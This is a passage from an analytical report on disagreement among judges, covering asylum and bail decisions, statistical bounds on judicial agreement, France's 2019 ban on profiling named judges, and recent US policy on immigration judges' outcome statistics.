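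*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences among bail magistrates in Harris County, Texas, without relying on written reasons. It analyzed 22,361 cases in which 21 magistrates chose between releasing defendants on a personal bond and requiring cash bail. The inputs came from court data and mostly described each defendant's criminal history. Short decision trees could reproduce most of the magistrates' decisions, but a tree that fit one magistrate often failed on another. Two magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger.

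Decisions in matched cases agreed 76% of the time when the same magistrate made both, and about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. These rates probably don't hold across all their cases. Magistrates granted a personal bond in only 17.5% of the cases, so two decisions drawn at random from the dataset would agree about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). The matched cases must have been more evenly split between the two outcomes.

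Manchanda and colleagues also looked for decisions that none of a magistrate's well-performing trees could predict. These made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. The researchers read the hearing records and other documents for a sample of them. In every case, the explanation was that the data contained an error, left out charges from another county, or lacked some detail that the magistrate had mentioned. Reading more of the case therefore made individual decisions look less arbitrary, but magistrates still gave different weight to the same recorded facts.

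### Which decisions get published

Even a perfect analysis of the texts would cover only the decisions that researchers can obtain. Canada withholds some refugee decisions for privacy reasons, and Barale and colleagues warn that their dataset may over- or under-represent particular judges or groups. Denmark's Board does not publish all its decisions either. Katsikouli and colleagues found that the yearly grant rates in their data matched the Board's official rates, and took this as a sign that the data were representative in that respect.

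Matching the overall rate does not make comparisons between judges safe, as an invented example shows.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual grants and refusals | 40 and 60 | 40 and 60 | 80 and 120 |
| Actual grant rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Published grants and refusals | 30 and 30 | 10 and 30 | 40 and 60 |
| Published grant rate | 50% | 25% | 40% |

The published decisions have the right overall grant rate, but Judge A appears twice as generous as Judge B. Similarly, the three judges who refused every claim in the Canadian data may have granted claims in decisions that the tribunal did not publish. Minors and LGBTQIA+ claimants appeared more often before those judges. Barale and colleagues suggest that the tribunal did not assign cases at random, but the same pattern could arise if it published some groups' successful claims less often.

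How much selection matters depends on the research question. In *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*, Rehaag (2026) used AI tools and human checks to analyze nearly 29,000 published Canadian decisions from 2006 to 2025. A law passed in March 2026 sends people who apply more than a year after first entering Canada to a weaker process, usually without a hearing. Rehaag found that about one in nine claims in the published record would have been late under this law.

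The true share could be higher or lower. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims are late, and the tribunal refuses 70% of the late claims and 40% of the others. If it publishes every refusal but only a quarter of the grants, late claims will make up 11% of the published decisions, compared with 8% of all claims. In a collection that contained only grants, they would make up 4%.

Rehaag also found that, among late claims, appeal bodies and courts were more likely to overturn refusals in cases about gender, sexual orientation or gender identity than in other cases. A reversal gives some outside evidence that the first decision was wrong, which a grant rate cannot provide. However, this evidence is available only for refusals that claimants challenged and whose review was published, and the reviewers may differ from one another as much as the original judges do.

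## A 2026 reanalysis that separates disparity from disagreement

Earlier studies found that judges of the same court grant asylum at very different rates. Auerbach and Sobel, statisticians at George Mason and Columbia universities, argue that researchers have misread these gaps. A grant rate is an average over many cases, so it doesn't show how often two judges would decide the same case differently. Auerbach and Sobel estimated how often that would happen, using affirmative claims filed between May 2007 and September 2014, and found "limited disparity and substantial potential agreement". They are right to separate disparity in grant rates from disagreement about individual cases, but their estimates still imply a lot of disagreement.

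### What two grant rates imply about agreement

If two judges each grant 50 of the same 100 claims, the gap between their grant rates is zero. They might have granted the same 50 and agreed on every claim, or one could have granted exactly the claims the other denied, so that they agreed on none.

Two judges with different grant rates must disagree on some claims. Suppose Judge A would grant 20 of 100 claims and Judge B would grant 60 of the same 100. In the table, *x* is the number of claims both would grant.

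| | B grants | B denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grants | *x* | 20 − *x* | 20 |
| A denies | 60 − *x* | 20 + *x* | 80 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judges disagree on (20 − *x*) + (60 − *x*) = 80 − 2*x* claims. Since A grants only 20, *x* must be between 0 and 20. They therefore disagree on at least 40 claims, if B grants every claim that A grants, and at most 80, if they grant none of the same claims.

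For any two grant rates *p* and *q*, the limits are

|*p* − *q*| ≤ share of cases decided differently ≤ the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. They show that a large gap in grant rates between judges with comparable cases proves disagreement, although a small gap is not evidence of agreement. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that one Miami judge granted 5% of Colombian claims and another granted 88%. If the two received comparable cases, they would disagree on 83% to 93% of them. Auerbach and Sobel calculate that the gap is still 71 points when these two judges, who had the lowest and highest grant rates, are excluded.

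US Supreme Court justices vote on the same cases, so their actual rate of disagreement can be compared with the bounds. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman 2014) developed the same approach to bounding disagreement. A draft of that article compares Justices Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who cast liberal votes in 29% and 62% of cases between the 2000 and 2009 terms. With those rates, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%, compared with the 55% expected if their votes had been unrelated. Immigration judges might also be nearer the lower limit, but they sit alone, while the justices discuss cases with one another.

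### Which judges could have received the same case

Comparing judges fairly mainly requires that each judge could have received the case and that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the choice of judge was unrelated to the strength of the claim.

According to GAO's *Executive Office For Immigration Review*, immigration courts relied mainly on an automated system to assign cases, but considered the type and complexity of cases when balancing judges' workloads, so assignment was not always a simple lottery. They also sent judges temporarily to courts that needed help. Balancing complexity might make judges' caseloads more similar, but giving certain types of case to certain judges would make them less similar.

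Some dockets are clear exceptions. A court may designate one judge to hear the cases of unaccompanied children. EOIR's *Additional Dedicated Docket Statistics* describes a separate docket in 11 cities, with its own hearing locations, for families who crossed the southwest border between ports of entry. Detained people also have separate courts, often inside prisons and jails and mostly outside major cities. Eagly and Shafer's *Detained Immigration Courts* (2024) counts more than 3.6 million cases in these courts since the early 1980s, and almost all the people in those cases were men from Latin America. A judge who sits only in such a court could not have received a case from the main court in New York.

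Within one ordinary docket, assignment may be close to random. Fischman tested whether New York judges received similar mixes of nationalities in 2003. The mixes were slightly more uneven than expected, but random assignment would produce mixes at least that uneven about 6% of the time. He suggested this was because some judges had been more active at certain times of year. The test can't show whether judges received equally strong claims.

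Because the mix of cases differs from court to court, Auerbach and Sobel compared judges only within a court. For each case, they picked an alternate judge at random from the others who held a master calendar hearing at the same court on the same day. They found an alternate for 92,218 of the 102,388 cases in the 16 busiest courts, though for only 163 of 1,329 in Charlotte.

The reanalysis also covers only affirmative claims, since people who apply defensively may already know who their judge is. It selects cases by filing date, because cases decided in a given period include both old, difficult claims and new ones that ended quickly.

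These choices deal with several weaknesses of earlier comparisons, but not with special dockets. A judge who handles children's cases may hold hearings on the same day as a colleague who doesn't. Auerbach and Sobel criticize earlier studies for overlooking special dockets, but did not use the applicant's age in their own analysis.

### Estimating a decision that nobody made

Auerbach and Sobel next estimated each applicant's chance of asylum before the assigned judge and before the alternate. They trained a separate model for each court, using Bayesian additive regression trees. A random forest counts the votes of its trees, whereas each of these models adds up small adjustments from 200 trees. The method is nonparametric, meaning it doesn't assume a fixed formula linking the facts to the outcome. Because it is also Bayesian, it produces many plausible estimates of each probability (5,000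 in this study), and their spread shows how uncertain the result is.

The model's inputs included the applicant's nationality and language, the number of relatives on the application, several dates and whether the person applied on time. They also included the judge's identity, sex and career history. They included no information about lawyers, because some applicants decided whether to have one after learning who their judge was.

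The researchers measured disparity in two ways. One is the average difference between a judge and the alternates, in which positive and negative differences cancel out. The other is the average size of the difference, regardless of sign. If a judge's grant rate is 20 percentage points above the alternates' rate for Chinese applicants and 20 points below it for an equal number of Indian applicants, the first measure is zero and the second is 20 points. The second measure is also the lowest possible rate of disagreement, because it averages |*p* − *q*| over the cases.

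Agreement is harder to estimate. For two judges whose chances of granting a particular claim are *p* and *q*, it equals

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + 2*c*

where *c*, the covariance of their decisions, shows how strongly they tend to grant the same claims among applicants with the same recorded facts. No record contains two judges' decisions on one claim, so *c* is unknown.

Auerbach and Sobel narrow the range by assuming that unrecorded evidence moves both judges in the same direction, so a document that makes one more likely to grant asylum doesn't make the other less likely to. They also assume that the judges would decide independently after seeing the same evidence. Together, these assumptions mean that *c* can't be negative. The first assumption is plausible for most evidence, since a medical report of torture should help an applicant before any judge. But a very polished account might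 strike one judge as credible and another as rehearsed.

The reanalysis uses the recorded facts as a benchmark to estimate how large *c* might be. An invented example with equal numbers of applicants from two countries shows how this works.

| | Country X | Country Y | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 grants | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Judge 2 grants | 70% | 10% | 40% |

The overall rates allow any level of agreement from 20% to 100%. Knowing the applicants' countries narrows this to between 50% and 90%. If the judges' decisions were unrelated, they would agree 52% of the time. But both judges favor people from X, and this shared response to a recorded fact raises the figure by 12 points, to 64%.

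The researchers use α for how much unrecorded evidence adds to agreement, relative to what recorded facts add. If α is 0, unrecorded evidence adds nothing and agreement stays at 64%. If α is 1, it adds another 12 points, raising agreement to 76%.

We can't determine α from the records. Auerbach and Sobel consider an α of 1 "more than reasonable", because the records contain nothing about the merits of individual claims. The argument is sensible, but all these applicants had already failed to persuade an asylum officer, so many of the clearest claims never reached a judge. Fischman describes a similar problem in ordinary lawsuits. If the strongest and weakest cases settle, judges who would rank all disputes in the same order may still disagree widely about the ones that remain.

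### How much agreement the study found

Averaged over the 16 courts, Auerbach and Sobel's estimates are as follows.

| Assumption | Agreement between two judges |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 62.7% |
| Decisions made at random at each court's grant rate | 67.5% |
| Unrecorded evidence adds nothing (α = 0) | 73% |
| It adds as much as the recorded facts (α = 1) | 78.2% |
| It adds twice as much (α = 2) | 82.7% |
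| It adds three times as much (α = 3) | 85.9% |
| Highest possible | 88.4% |

With α at 1, a second judge would have reached a different result in 21.8% of cases, or about 20,000 of the 92,218. Even at the highest possible level of agreement, the estimate is about 10,700 cases.

The average depends heavily on two different courts, New York and Los Angeles, which supplied 68% of the cases. New York granted 55.8% of claims. The average difference between a judge and an alternate there was 21 points, and agreement with α at 0 was only about 60%. Los Angeles granted 8.8% of claims, with an average difference of 5.8 points and agreement above 80%.

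Courts with similar grant rates can still differ in agreement. Washington granted 33.7% of claims and Chicago 29.9%, but with α at 0, agreement was 78% in Washington and 63% in Chicago. The recorded facts apparently separated likely winners from likely losers much better in Washington.

Among New York's 20 busiest judges, seven had grant rates at least 22 points above or below the court's average. Adjusting for the cases they heard brought only one of the seven much closer to their colleagues. Auerbach and Sobel count six outliers, whose average difference from alternates was more than 30 points, and conclude that disagreement is not widespread in the court. But six is 30% of the 20 judges, and Ramji-Nogales and colleagues had classed a similar share, about a third, of the judges in New York, Los Angeles and Miami as outliers. The two studies used different years and definitions, but they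 found rather similar shares of outliers and described them in opposite terms.

Most of New York's other busy judges were only about 4 points more generous than their alternates on average, but in a given case the two typically differed by about 18 points in one direction or the other. Some of this difference comes from comparing the judges with outliers, and some may be noise, because errors in the estimates don't cancel out when the direction of each difference is ignored. Even so, 18 points seems too large to call limited.

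### What 78% agreement means for an applicant

Auerbach and Sobel illustrate their main estimate with eight judges, seven of whom would decide a case the same way. Two judges picked at random would then agree 75% of the time (7/8 × 6/7), close to the estimated 78.2%.

A much less reassuring court could produce the same 75%. Suppose all eight judges agree in nine cases out of 16 and split four against four in the other seven. Two randomly chosen judges would always agree in the first group and would agree 3/7 of the time in the second, which averages to exactly 75%. In this court, 44% of applicants would have an even chance of winning or losing, depending on which judge they were assigned. The average doesn't show which description is closer to the truth.

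The disagreement rate also combines applicants who won asylum with those who lost, although most applicants in these courts lost. Based on the court grant rates, about 31% of the cases in the comparison ended in a grant. If assigned judges and alternates are equally generous on average, as random assignment implies, half of the disagreements are cases that only the assigned judge would grant. With disagreement at 21.8%, these make up 10.9% of all cases, or about 35% of the grants, so roughly a third of the people who won asylum would have lost before another eligible judge. Even at the highest possible agreement, the figure would be about 18%. Auerbach and Sobel define a measure for this question but report no estimates of it.

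They also reject Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that compares agreement with the level expected by chance. They see no reason to use chance as the benchmark because it assumes the judges' decisions are unrelated, which they consider unlikely when both judges rely on some of the same features of a case. But without some benchmark, agreement can look impressive just because a court grants few claims. Atlanta granted 1.7%, and judges who granted that share at random would agree 96.6% of the time. Over all 16 courts, such random decisions would agree 67.5% of the time, and the estimate of 78.2% is about a third of the way from there to perfect agreement.

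### Which of the earlier gaps remain

Auerbach and Sobel point out that the largest gap in grant rates within a court exaggerates how much a typical pair of judges differ. TRAC's 2017 list can be used to check by how much. The last column below shows the average gap across every pair of judges, with each judge weighted equally.

| Court | Judges | Gap between extremes | Average gap between two judges |
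|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 35 | 55.5 points | 16 points |
| Los Angeles | 34 | 68.1 points | 22 points |
| San Francisco | 21 | 87.7 points | 24 points |

Averaging shrinks the gap by about two-thirds or more, but the remaining gap is still substantial. If the judges' cases are comparable, the average gap is the lowest possible rate of disagreement, so two randomly chosen judges in these courts would disagree on at least 16% to 24% of the claims they ruled on.

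Timing may explain part of this if the judges served in different years. According to GAO, annual grant rates for affirmative claims ranged from 21% to 44% between fiscal years 2008 and 2014. Comparing judges who held hearings on the same day largely avoids this problem.

In Los Angeles, much of the contrast between the studies comes from how they define a grant rate. The judges on TRAC's list granted 32% of the claims they ruled on. Auerbach and Sobel also count claims that ended without a ruling, which helps lower the rate to 8.8%. If about a quarter of every judge's cases reached a ruling, TRAC's lowest and highest rates of 2.5% and 70.6% would become 0.6% and 18%. Both would be within 10 points of the court's average, the same range Auerbach and Sobel found for its busiest judges. The disparity would look much smaller, but an applicant whose claim reached a ruling would still be 28 times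 as likely to win before the most generous judge as before the harshest.

### How the adjustment could hide differences between judges

Counting cases that end without a ruling can also raise the measured rate of agreement between judges. If 60 of 100 cases would close without a ruling under either of two judges, and the judges would disagree on 16 of the other 40, they would agree in 84% of all cases but only 60% of those that need a ruling. About 60% of the cases in Auerbach and Sobel's data ended without a grant or denial.

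Leaving these cases out would cause a different error. Fischman found that New York applicants were more likely to abandon or withdraw claims before judges who granted less asylum, so some of these cases end this way because of the judge. Researchers could report results with and without these cases, since neither version is right for every purpose.

Another problem is that the study links each outcome to the first judge, although 28.7% of cases later changed judges. This protects the comparison from reassignments that weren't random, but it can make judges look more alike than they are. Suppose two judges would grant 20% and 60% of claims, and 28.7% of each judge's cases move to colleagues who grant 40%. If the first judge has no lasting influence on those cases, the rates linked to the two judges become 26% and 54%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 28.

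The statistical model could shrink differences between judges further. It pulls uncertain estimates toward a common value, which removes noise but can also remove real differences when judges have few cases, as in Seattle, where 15 judges shared 896. The model could also attribute part of a judge's effect to the hearing date if that judge heard most of the cases on certain dates. Auerbach and Sobel tried three other models and got similar results, which makes an error specific to one model less likely. However, all four models used the same cases and the same definition of a grant, and linked each case to the first judge assigned. In New York, where judges had more cases, most of the outliers remained after the adjustment.

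### Chinese claims in New York

Fischman's draft is a useful comparison because it makes the cases more alike without a complex model. He used 2,593 affirmative claims from 2003 by Chinese applicants in New York. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, grant rates were spread fairly evenly from 2% to 89%.

From these rates, Fischman estimated that two randomly chosen judges would disagree on between 28.8% and 51.7% of claims. Allowing for chance lowers the minimum to 26.6%. Nationality, type of application, court and year can't explain this result, because they were the same for everyone. He counted abandoned and withdrawn claims as not granted, as Auerbach and Sobel did, so that choice can't explain it either. His minimum is somewhat higher than the 21% that their estimates imply for New York a few years later. His study covers only one nationality, but it shows that large disagreements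 can remain after a careful comparison.

Fischman also asked how many decisions must have been wrong. If every case has one correct outcome, judges with comparable cases share a single correct grant rate, and a judge whose rate is 30 points away from it must be wrong in at least 30% of cases. Nobody knows the correct rate, but the minimum number of errors is lowest if the correct rate is the median judge's rate. For example, seven judges who grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of claims have a median of 30%. Their rates differ from the median by an average of 12.9 points, so at least 12.9% of their decisions are wrong.

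For the New York claims, the minimum error rate is about 20%. It falls to about 10% if the law allows either outcome in a fifth of cases. Every decision could have been correct only if either outcome was lawful in at least 84% of cases. These figures don't identify which judges were wrong, and the true error rate could be much higher if the median judge was too strict or too generous.

### Two Canadian judges on one file

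Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, came closer to observing agreement directly. He studied Canada's Federal Court, which reviews refusals by the country's refugee board. One judge reads the written file and decides whether the applicant has an arguable case. If so, the case goes to a hearing, where a judge, usually a different one, decides whether to overturn the refusal. The court assigns judges to both stages almost at random. Judges approved 14% of cases at the first stage and 44% of those at the second.

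The second decision helps to check the first. Suppose two first-stage judges each approve 14 of 100 comparable cases, and eight of Judge A's approved cases later succeed, compared with five of Judge B's. Their approval rates are the same, but Judge A is better at picking cases that colleagues also find strong. Norris used such differences to estimate how consistently each judge assessed cases, separately from how generous the judge was.

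Norris estimated that first-stage judges with nearly equal approval rates would disagree on 13.2% of cases. Because few applicants succeeded at that stage, this means that a similarly strict colleague would have rejected, on average, 57.6% of the cases that a judge approved. In *Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics* (2018), he describes disagreement of about 13% as roughly halfway between perfect consistency and tossing coins.

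Over all pairs of judges, including those with different approval rates, disagreement rose to 23.1%. The differences in approval rates alone would require a disagreement rate of only about 8%. Comparing grant rates can therefore greatly understate disagreement, which is the opposite of the error that Auerbach and Sobel attribute to earlier asylum studies.

No second judge saw the cases that first judges rejected, so the Canadian estimates also depend on the statistical distributions that Norris assumed for the strength of cases and for judges' errors. To get the 13.2%, Norris also assumed that two judges' errors on the same file are unrelated. Without that assumption, the minimum is 3.6%. The judges were deciding whether a refusal was reasonable, not whether someone was a refugee, so the percentages may not apply to American immigration courts.

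Norris found little sign that particular pairs of judges shared a legal philosophy, because pairs did not agree more often than his model predicted. He concluded that most of the inconsistency came from judges misreading the strength of cases. Judges became much more consistent during their first year and kept improving for at least ten years. Those appointed after a 1988 reform, which let expert committees block unqualified candidates, were also more consistent than earlier appointees.

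## France's 2019 ban on profiling judges

All these comparisons depend on knowing which decisions the same judge made. In France, reusing judges' names to make such comparisons has been a crime since 2019. The ban followed a dispute over a website that compared judges' rulings in cases about foreigners.

### The Supra Legem website

In 2016, Michaël Benesty was a tax lawyer at Deloitte who did machine learning on the side. In *The Judge Statistical Data Ban*, Benesty (2019) recalls building a tool to find cases that the tax administration had lost, which are hard to find by hand. After hearing that some judges were biased in cases about foreigners, he used the tool to look for such bias. He and a friend, the Google engineer Anthony Sypniewski, then put it online as a free website called Supra Legem. Its software extracted details such as the topic and the winner from public court decisions.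 Users could see figures for each judge and open the decisions behind them.

The comparisons that caused the dispute mainly concerned orders to leave France. Benesty calls these asylum cases, but in France a separate agency and a specialized court handle asylum claims, while the ordinary administrative courts review removal orders. He found that some judges rejected close to 100% of challenges to these orders, in hundreds of cases a year, while others in the same court rejected very few. The gaps were stable from year to year. Since courts assigned cases at random, he saw "no reasonable explanation" for them.

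With hundreds of cases per judge, chance can't explain gaps of that size, but differences between the cases might. For example, some judges may have handled more of the urgent challenges from detained people, who have less time to prepare. Reading the decisions behind a figure would confirm how many challenges a judge had rejected, but not whether a colleague would have accepted them.

A month before publishing an article that named judges, Benesty and Sypniewski sent their slides to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They got no answer, and Benesty later learned that the court's outdated web browser could not open the slides. After the article appeared, judges from all over France emailed him. About two-thirds were angry about the names and insisted that the figures contained an error, though none could identify it. The rest accepted that there was a problem but still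 opposed naming anyone. The website has since closed.

Benesty, writing as pommedeterresautee in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, later denied that the pair had been trying to score judges and said that names don't improve the model. This denial is hard to reconcile with his 2019 account, in which the website gave "some measures of bias for each judge". The judge's identity did improve predictions in the American asylum data and in Zambrano's French custody cases, though names may well be useless for finding tax cases.

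### How Parliament arrived at the ban

An October 2016 law required French courts to publish their decisions free online. The Ministry of Justice asked a law professor, Loïc Cadiet, to study how to do this. According to the pommedeterresautee post, judges' unions repeatedly cited Supra Legem at his hearings. One union of administrative judges feared that people would label judges as for or against foreigners and try to have them removed from cases. Most of the unions wanted to keep names out of the published decisions, but the Syndicat de la magistrature objected that judges "must not hide".

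Cadiet's report warned about profiling but recommended fairly mild measures for "predictive justice" tools. According to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, these were transparency, light public oversight and certification.

The upper house, the Sénat, wanted to prevent readers from identifying judges at all, while the lower house wanted to keep judges' names in published decisions unless this endangered someone's safety or privacy. Forteza and Belhamiti (2018), in *Amendement n° CL721*, argued that trials are public and that no European country hid its judges' names. They proposed publishing the names and forbidding any reuse of them, but the amendment lapsed. Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018), in *Amendement n° 1425*, then proposed a narrower ban, which became part of Article 33 of Law 2019-222 of March 23, 2019.

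### What the law forbids

Article 33 forbids people to reuse the identity data of judges, prosecutors and court clerks to "evaluate, analyze, compare or predict" their professional practices, "real or supposed". It applies if this is the purpose or the effect of the reuse, so someone who never meant to rank judges could still break the law. Terlier and colleagues said they wanted to prevent claims such as that one judge is harsher than another, or that a judge sides with women more often than with men.

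The ban has no exception for researchers, journalists or people with a case before the judge. It allows statistics about whole courts or types of case, and predictions that leave out the judge's identity. It is less clear whether the ban covers decisions obtained outside the public database. The ban is part of the rules on open data, and its sponsors said they aimed to prevent this kind of reuse "in the context of open data".

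The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, the same as for collecting personal data unfairly. French criminal law allows fines of up to €1.5 million for companies, five times the limit for individuals. Offenders can also face sanctions under data protection law.

The Constitutional Council, which can strike down laws before they take effect, upheld the ban in its decision 2019-778 DC of March 21, 2019. It reasoned that Parliament wanted to prevent profiling that could lead people to pressure judges or choose courts strategically, either of which could distort the working of justice. It rejected objections that the ban treated litigants unequally and upset the balance between the two sides in a trial. The Council based its reasoning on harms that profiling might cause, without relying on evidence that it had already caused them.

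### Enforcement and attempts to hide the names

The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), the largest union of French judges and prosecutors, complained that people could spread profiles of judges on social media despite the ban, but it mentioned no prosecutions. It wanted the law to require removing all judges' and clerks' names from published decisions, as Luxembourg does. Judges can already ask to have their names hidden for safety or privacy reasons, but the union said the original decision may still appear in search engines even when a request succeeds.

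A working group led by Daniel Ludet, a retired judge of France's highest civil and criminal court, reached a similar view in the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025). The group agreed almost unanimously that published decisions should omit the names of judges, clerks and lawyers. Under its proposals, publishers, technology companies and researchers could get fuller versions under license, generally for a fee, and the ban on profiling would stay as it was.

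In 2026, Parliament considered hiding judges' names as part of a criminal justice bill. Article 10 of the bill covered published decisions and copies given to outsiders, according to an amendment filed in the Assemblée nationale, though the Sénat had decided that lawyers' names should stay visible. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, persuaded the Assemblée to delete the article to protect public scrutiny of the courts. The two houses did not restore it when they negotiated the final text. Anne Bergantz, who presented that text on July 8, said she regretted this because artificial intelligence made anonymity an "indispensable protection" against profiling and threats (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral*, 2026). Parliament adopted the bill the next day (Sénat, *Séance du 9 juillet 2026*, 2026). Published decisions therefore still name judges, and the ban on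 profiling them remains.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no equivalent of the French ban. Its high-risk rules cover systems that help public authorities examine asylum applications, including by assessing the reliability of evidence, and systems that help courts research or interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use, so a tool that profiles judges for law firms, journalists or applicants would generally fall outside both categories. The rules would probably cover a tool that suggested a ruling to a judge based on that judge's past decisions, and a tool that a ministry used to evaluate judges' performance might fall under separate rules on employment. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

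### Studying judges without naming them

French researchers can still study differences between judges if they hide the judges' identities. Zambrano obtained custody rulings through his university's subscription to a database covering all 36 French appeal courts. He replaced the judges' names with codes so that he could still group the rulings by judge, then trained a separate model on each judge's rulings.

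It is unclear whether replacing judges' names with codes satisfies the law. Zambrano's models still analyze, compare and predict the practices of individual judges, so his compliance depends on whether the codes count as identity data. Someone also has to use the names to assign the codes, and the ban doesn't explicitly allow that step.

A code may also fail to hide the judge's identity. Ludet's group defines pseudonymized data as data that nobody can link to a particular person without additional information. For court rulings, that information may be the original decision, which names the judge. If a dataset gave each ruling's court and date along with the judge's code, anyone with access to the decisions could match them to the dataset and recover the name. The risk is greatest in small courts. Zambrano's data contain only 12 rulings from Cayenne, in French Guiana, so the court's name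 alone would narrow the search to very few judges.

Giving several judges the same case file would avoid the problem of reusing their past decisions. Zambrano considered such an experiment but found recruiting judges impractical because they tend to be offended by the suggestion that they are inconsistent.

### The case for the ban

Supporters of the ban fear that judges would change their decisions under pressure. The Union syndicale des magistrats argues that critics could use statistics to call a judge too lenient or too harsh without checking whether the rulings followed the law. A judge might then rule closer to the average to avoid attention, even if the average was wrong. *Refugee Roulette* opposed quotas for American judges partly for the same reason.

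In one of the union's own examples, however, the press had named a judge, and a parent at a school demanded that she explain an acquittal. In another, someone confronted a judge on vacation about her decisions on foreigners. The union doesn't link either incident to statistics, so the ban might not have prevented either. Removing names from published decisions would protect judges a little more, but reporters could still name them. The dismissals of American immigration judges in 2025 and 2026, covered in the next section, are more relevant to whether outcome statistics threaten judges' independence.

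People might also use the statistics to seek a favorable judge. Someone challenging a French removal order has little choice of court and can't pick the judge, but could withdraw the case or ask for another judge. Fischman found some evidence of such behavior in the United States, where New York asylum applicants were more likely to abandon or withdraw claims before stricter judges. But experienced lawyers often know judges' reputations without statistics. Banning the figures would not stop them from using that knowledge, but it would leave people without such lawyers less informed.

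The union also warns that statistics can mislead, because panels decide many French cases and their members change at almost every hearing. Suppose a presiding judge who votes for the applicant in 40% of cases sits with two colleagues, and the majority decides. If the three vote independently, the panel's results depend heavily on the colleagues.

| How often each colleague votes for the applicant | How often the panel rules for the applicant |
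|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 40% | 35% |
| 70% | 66% |

A website that attributed every ruling to the presiding judge could make the same person look very strict or very generous. But a careful researcher could record all three panel members, and frequent changes in the panel would help show how results varied when the presiding judge sat with different colleagues. The problem also doesn't arise when a judge sits alone, as in some removal cases. The ban prevents researchers from publishing these better comparisons of named judges as well as the misleading ones.

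### The case against the ban

The ban makes it a crime to use a judge's name to show that the judge rejects nearly every challenge to a removal order while colleagues with similar cases do not. Appeals cannot fully replace such comparisons, because they deal with one case at a time and only when someone appeals. In an amendment filed in the Assemblée nationale, K/Bidi and colleagues argued that citizens, journalists and researchers need full access to understand how the courts work. In another, members of the right-wing National Rally objected that judges rule in the name of the French people and should not be anonymous. Both groups were opposing the hiding of names, but the argument about scrutiny also applies to the ban.

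Supporters of the ban can reply that researchers may still measure gaps between judges by using codes instead of names, and that this is enough to justify better training or clearer rules. Codes would let the public see that a court has a problem, but an applicant could not use them to find out whether their own judge was an outlier. It is also unclear whether the ban allows a court's own managers to use names to find the judges who need help.

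K/Bidi and colleagues also warned that hiding names would favor wealthy companies, which could build private databases or work out the missing information. The ban on profiling is formally fairer because it applies to companies too, but the authorities can easily spot a public website like Supra Legem and not a spreadsheet inside a law firm. The ban is therefore likely to deter people who publish their results more than those who keep them private. As a party to every removal case, the government has a further advantage because its lawyers can learn a judge's habits from experience, while most foreigners appear before the judge only once.

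### How the American records differ

The US government does not forbid such comparisons and releases the data that make them possible. TRAC publishes reports on hundreds of immigration judges by name. In France, doing the same with published decisions would be a crime. Some of the American research, including Auerbach and Sobel's estimates of how often two judges would agree, could probably continue under French rules if researchers replaced the names with codes. Research on judges' backgrounds would be harder, because researchers generally need to know who a judge is to find biographical details like those Chen and Eagel used.

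Published French decisions usually give the judge's reasons, unlike the American hearing records. French researchers can read those reasons one decision at a time, but they risk prosecution if they use the judge's name to look for a pattern across decisions.

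## Outcome statistics and the dismissal of US immigration judges, 2025 to 2026

French judges' unions feared that statistics on rulings would expose judges to public pressure. American immigration judges face a more direct risk because their employer, the Justice Department, holds similar statistics and claims the power to dismiss judges at will. It has dismissed more than 100 since January 2025, and judges who granted asylum more often than their colleagues were much more likely to lose their jobs. The department gave the dismissed judges no individual reasons, and grant rates alone can't show why it dismissed them.

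### How the agency changed its policy on outcomes

At the end of President Trump's first term, EOIR rejected evaluating judges by their outcomes. EOIR's *Myths vs Facts About Immigration Proceedings* (2020) called it a myth that judges who grant more asylum are better. It pointed out that filing deadlines, criminal convictions and binding rulings of federal appeals courts all affect grant rates.

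James McHenry, then EOIR's director, made this formal policy a month later in memorandum PM 21-15, *Adjudicator Independence and Impartiality* (McHenry, 2021). He wrote that granting or denying too many applications "relative to some arbitrary benchmark" was not a proper ground for discipline. He argued that there is no accepted way to tell whether a decision was correct, and that people can manipulate outcome statistics by leaving out certain outcomes. To show that an extreme rate need not mean bias, he pointed out that federal district courts had recently granted less than 1% of habeas petitions (challenges to unlawful imprisonment) outside death penalty cases, and he thought nobody could reasonably conclude that all those judges were biased.

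In August 2025, EOIR's acting director, Sirce Owen, replaced this memo with PM 25-42, also titled *Adjudicator Independence and Impartiality* (Owen, 2025). Owen kept the statement that it is inappropriate to evaluate judges simply by outcomes, but added the words "in a vacuum". She dropped McHenry's criticisms of outcome statistics and the sentence about benchmarks, and wrote instead that "statistically improbable outcome metrics" may indicate systematic bias or a failure to follow the law, and may warrant "close examination and potential action".

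These two positions can be consistent. An unusual grant rate could lead a supervisor to read a judge's decisions, which might show whether the judge had misapplied the law. *Refugee Roulette* recommended much the same, though it opposed disciplining judges for an unusual rate alone. But Owen did not say what a supervisor would have to find before acting. She also dropped McHenry's reference to how a judge's decisions fare on appeal, which is one of the few outside checks on whether those decisions were right.

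Two months earlier, Owen had issued PM 25-33, a warning about bias against the Department of Homeland Security, which argues for deportation in court. In *Neutrality and Impartiality in Immigration Court Proceedings* (Owen, 2025), she wrote that biased judges could face discipline and that those who preferred to be policy advocates "should consider transitioning to alternate career paths". One of her examples was a judge who grants a motion when it helps the immigrant but denies an identical one when it helps the government. Comparing identical motions would test for bias much better than comparing grant rates, because the legal question stays the same.

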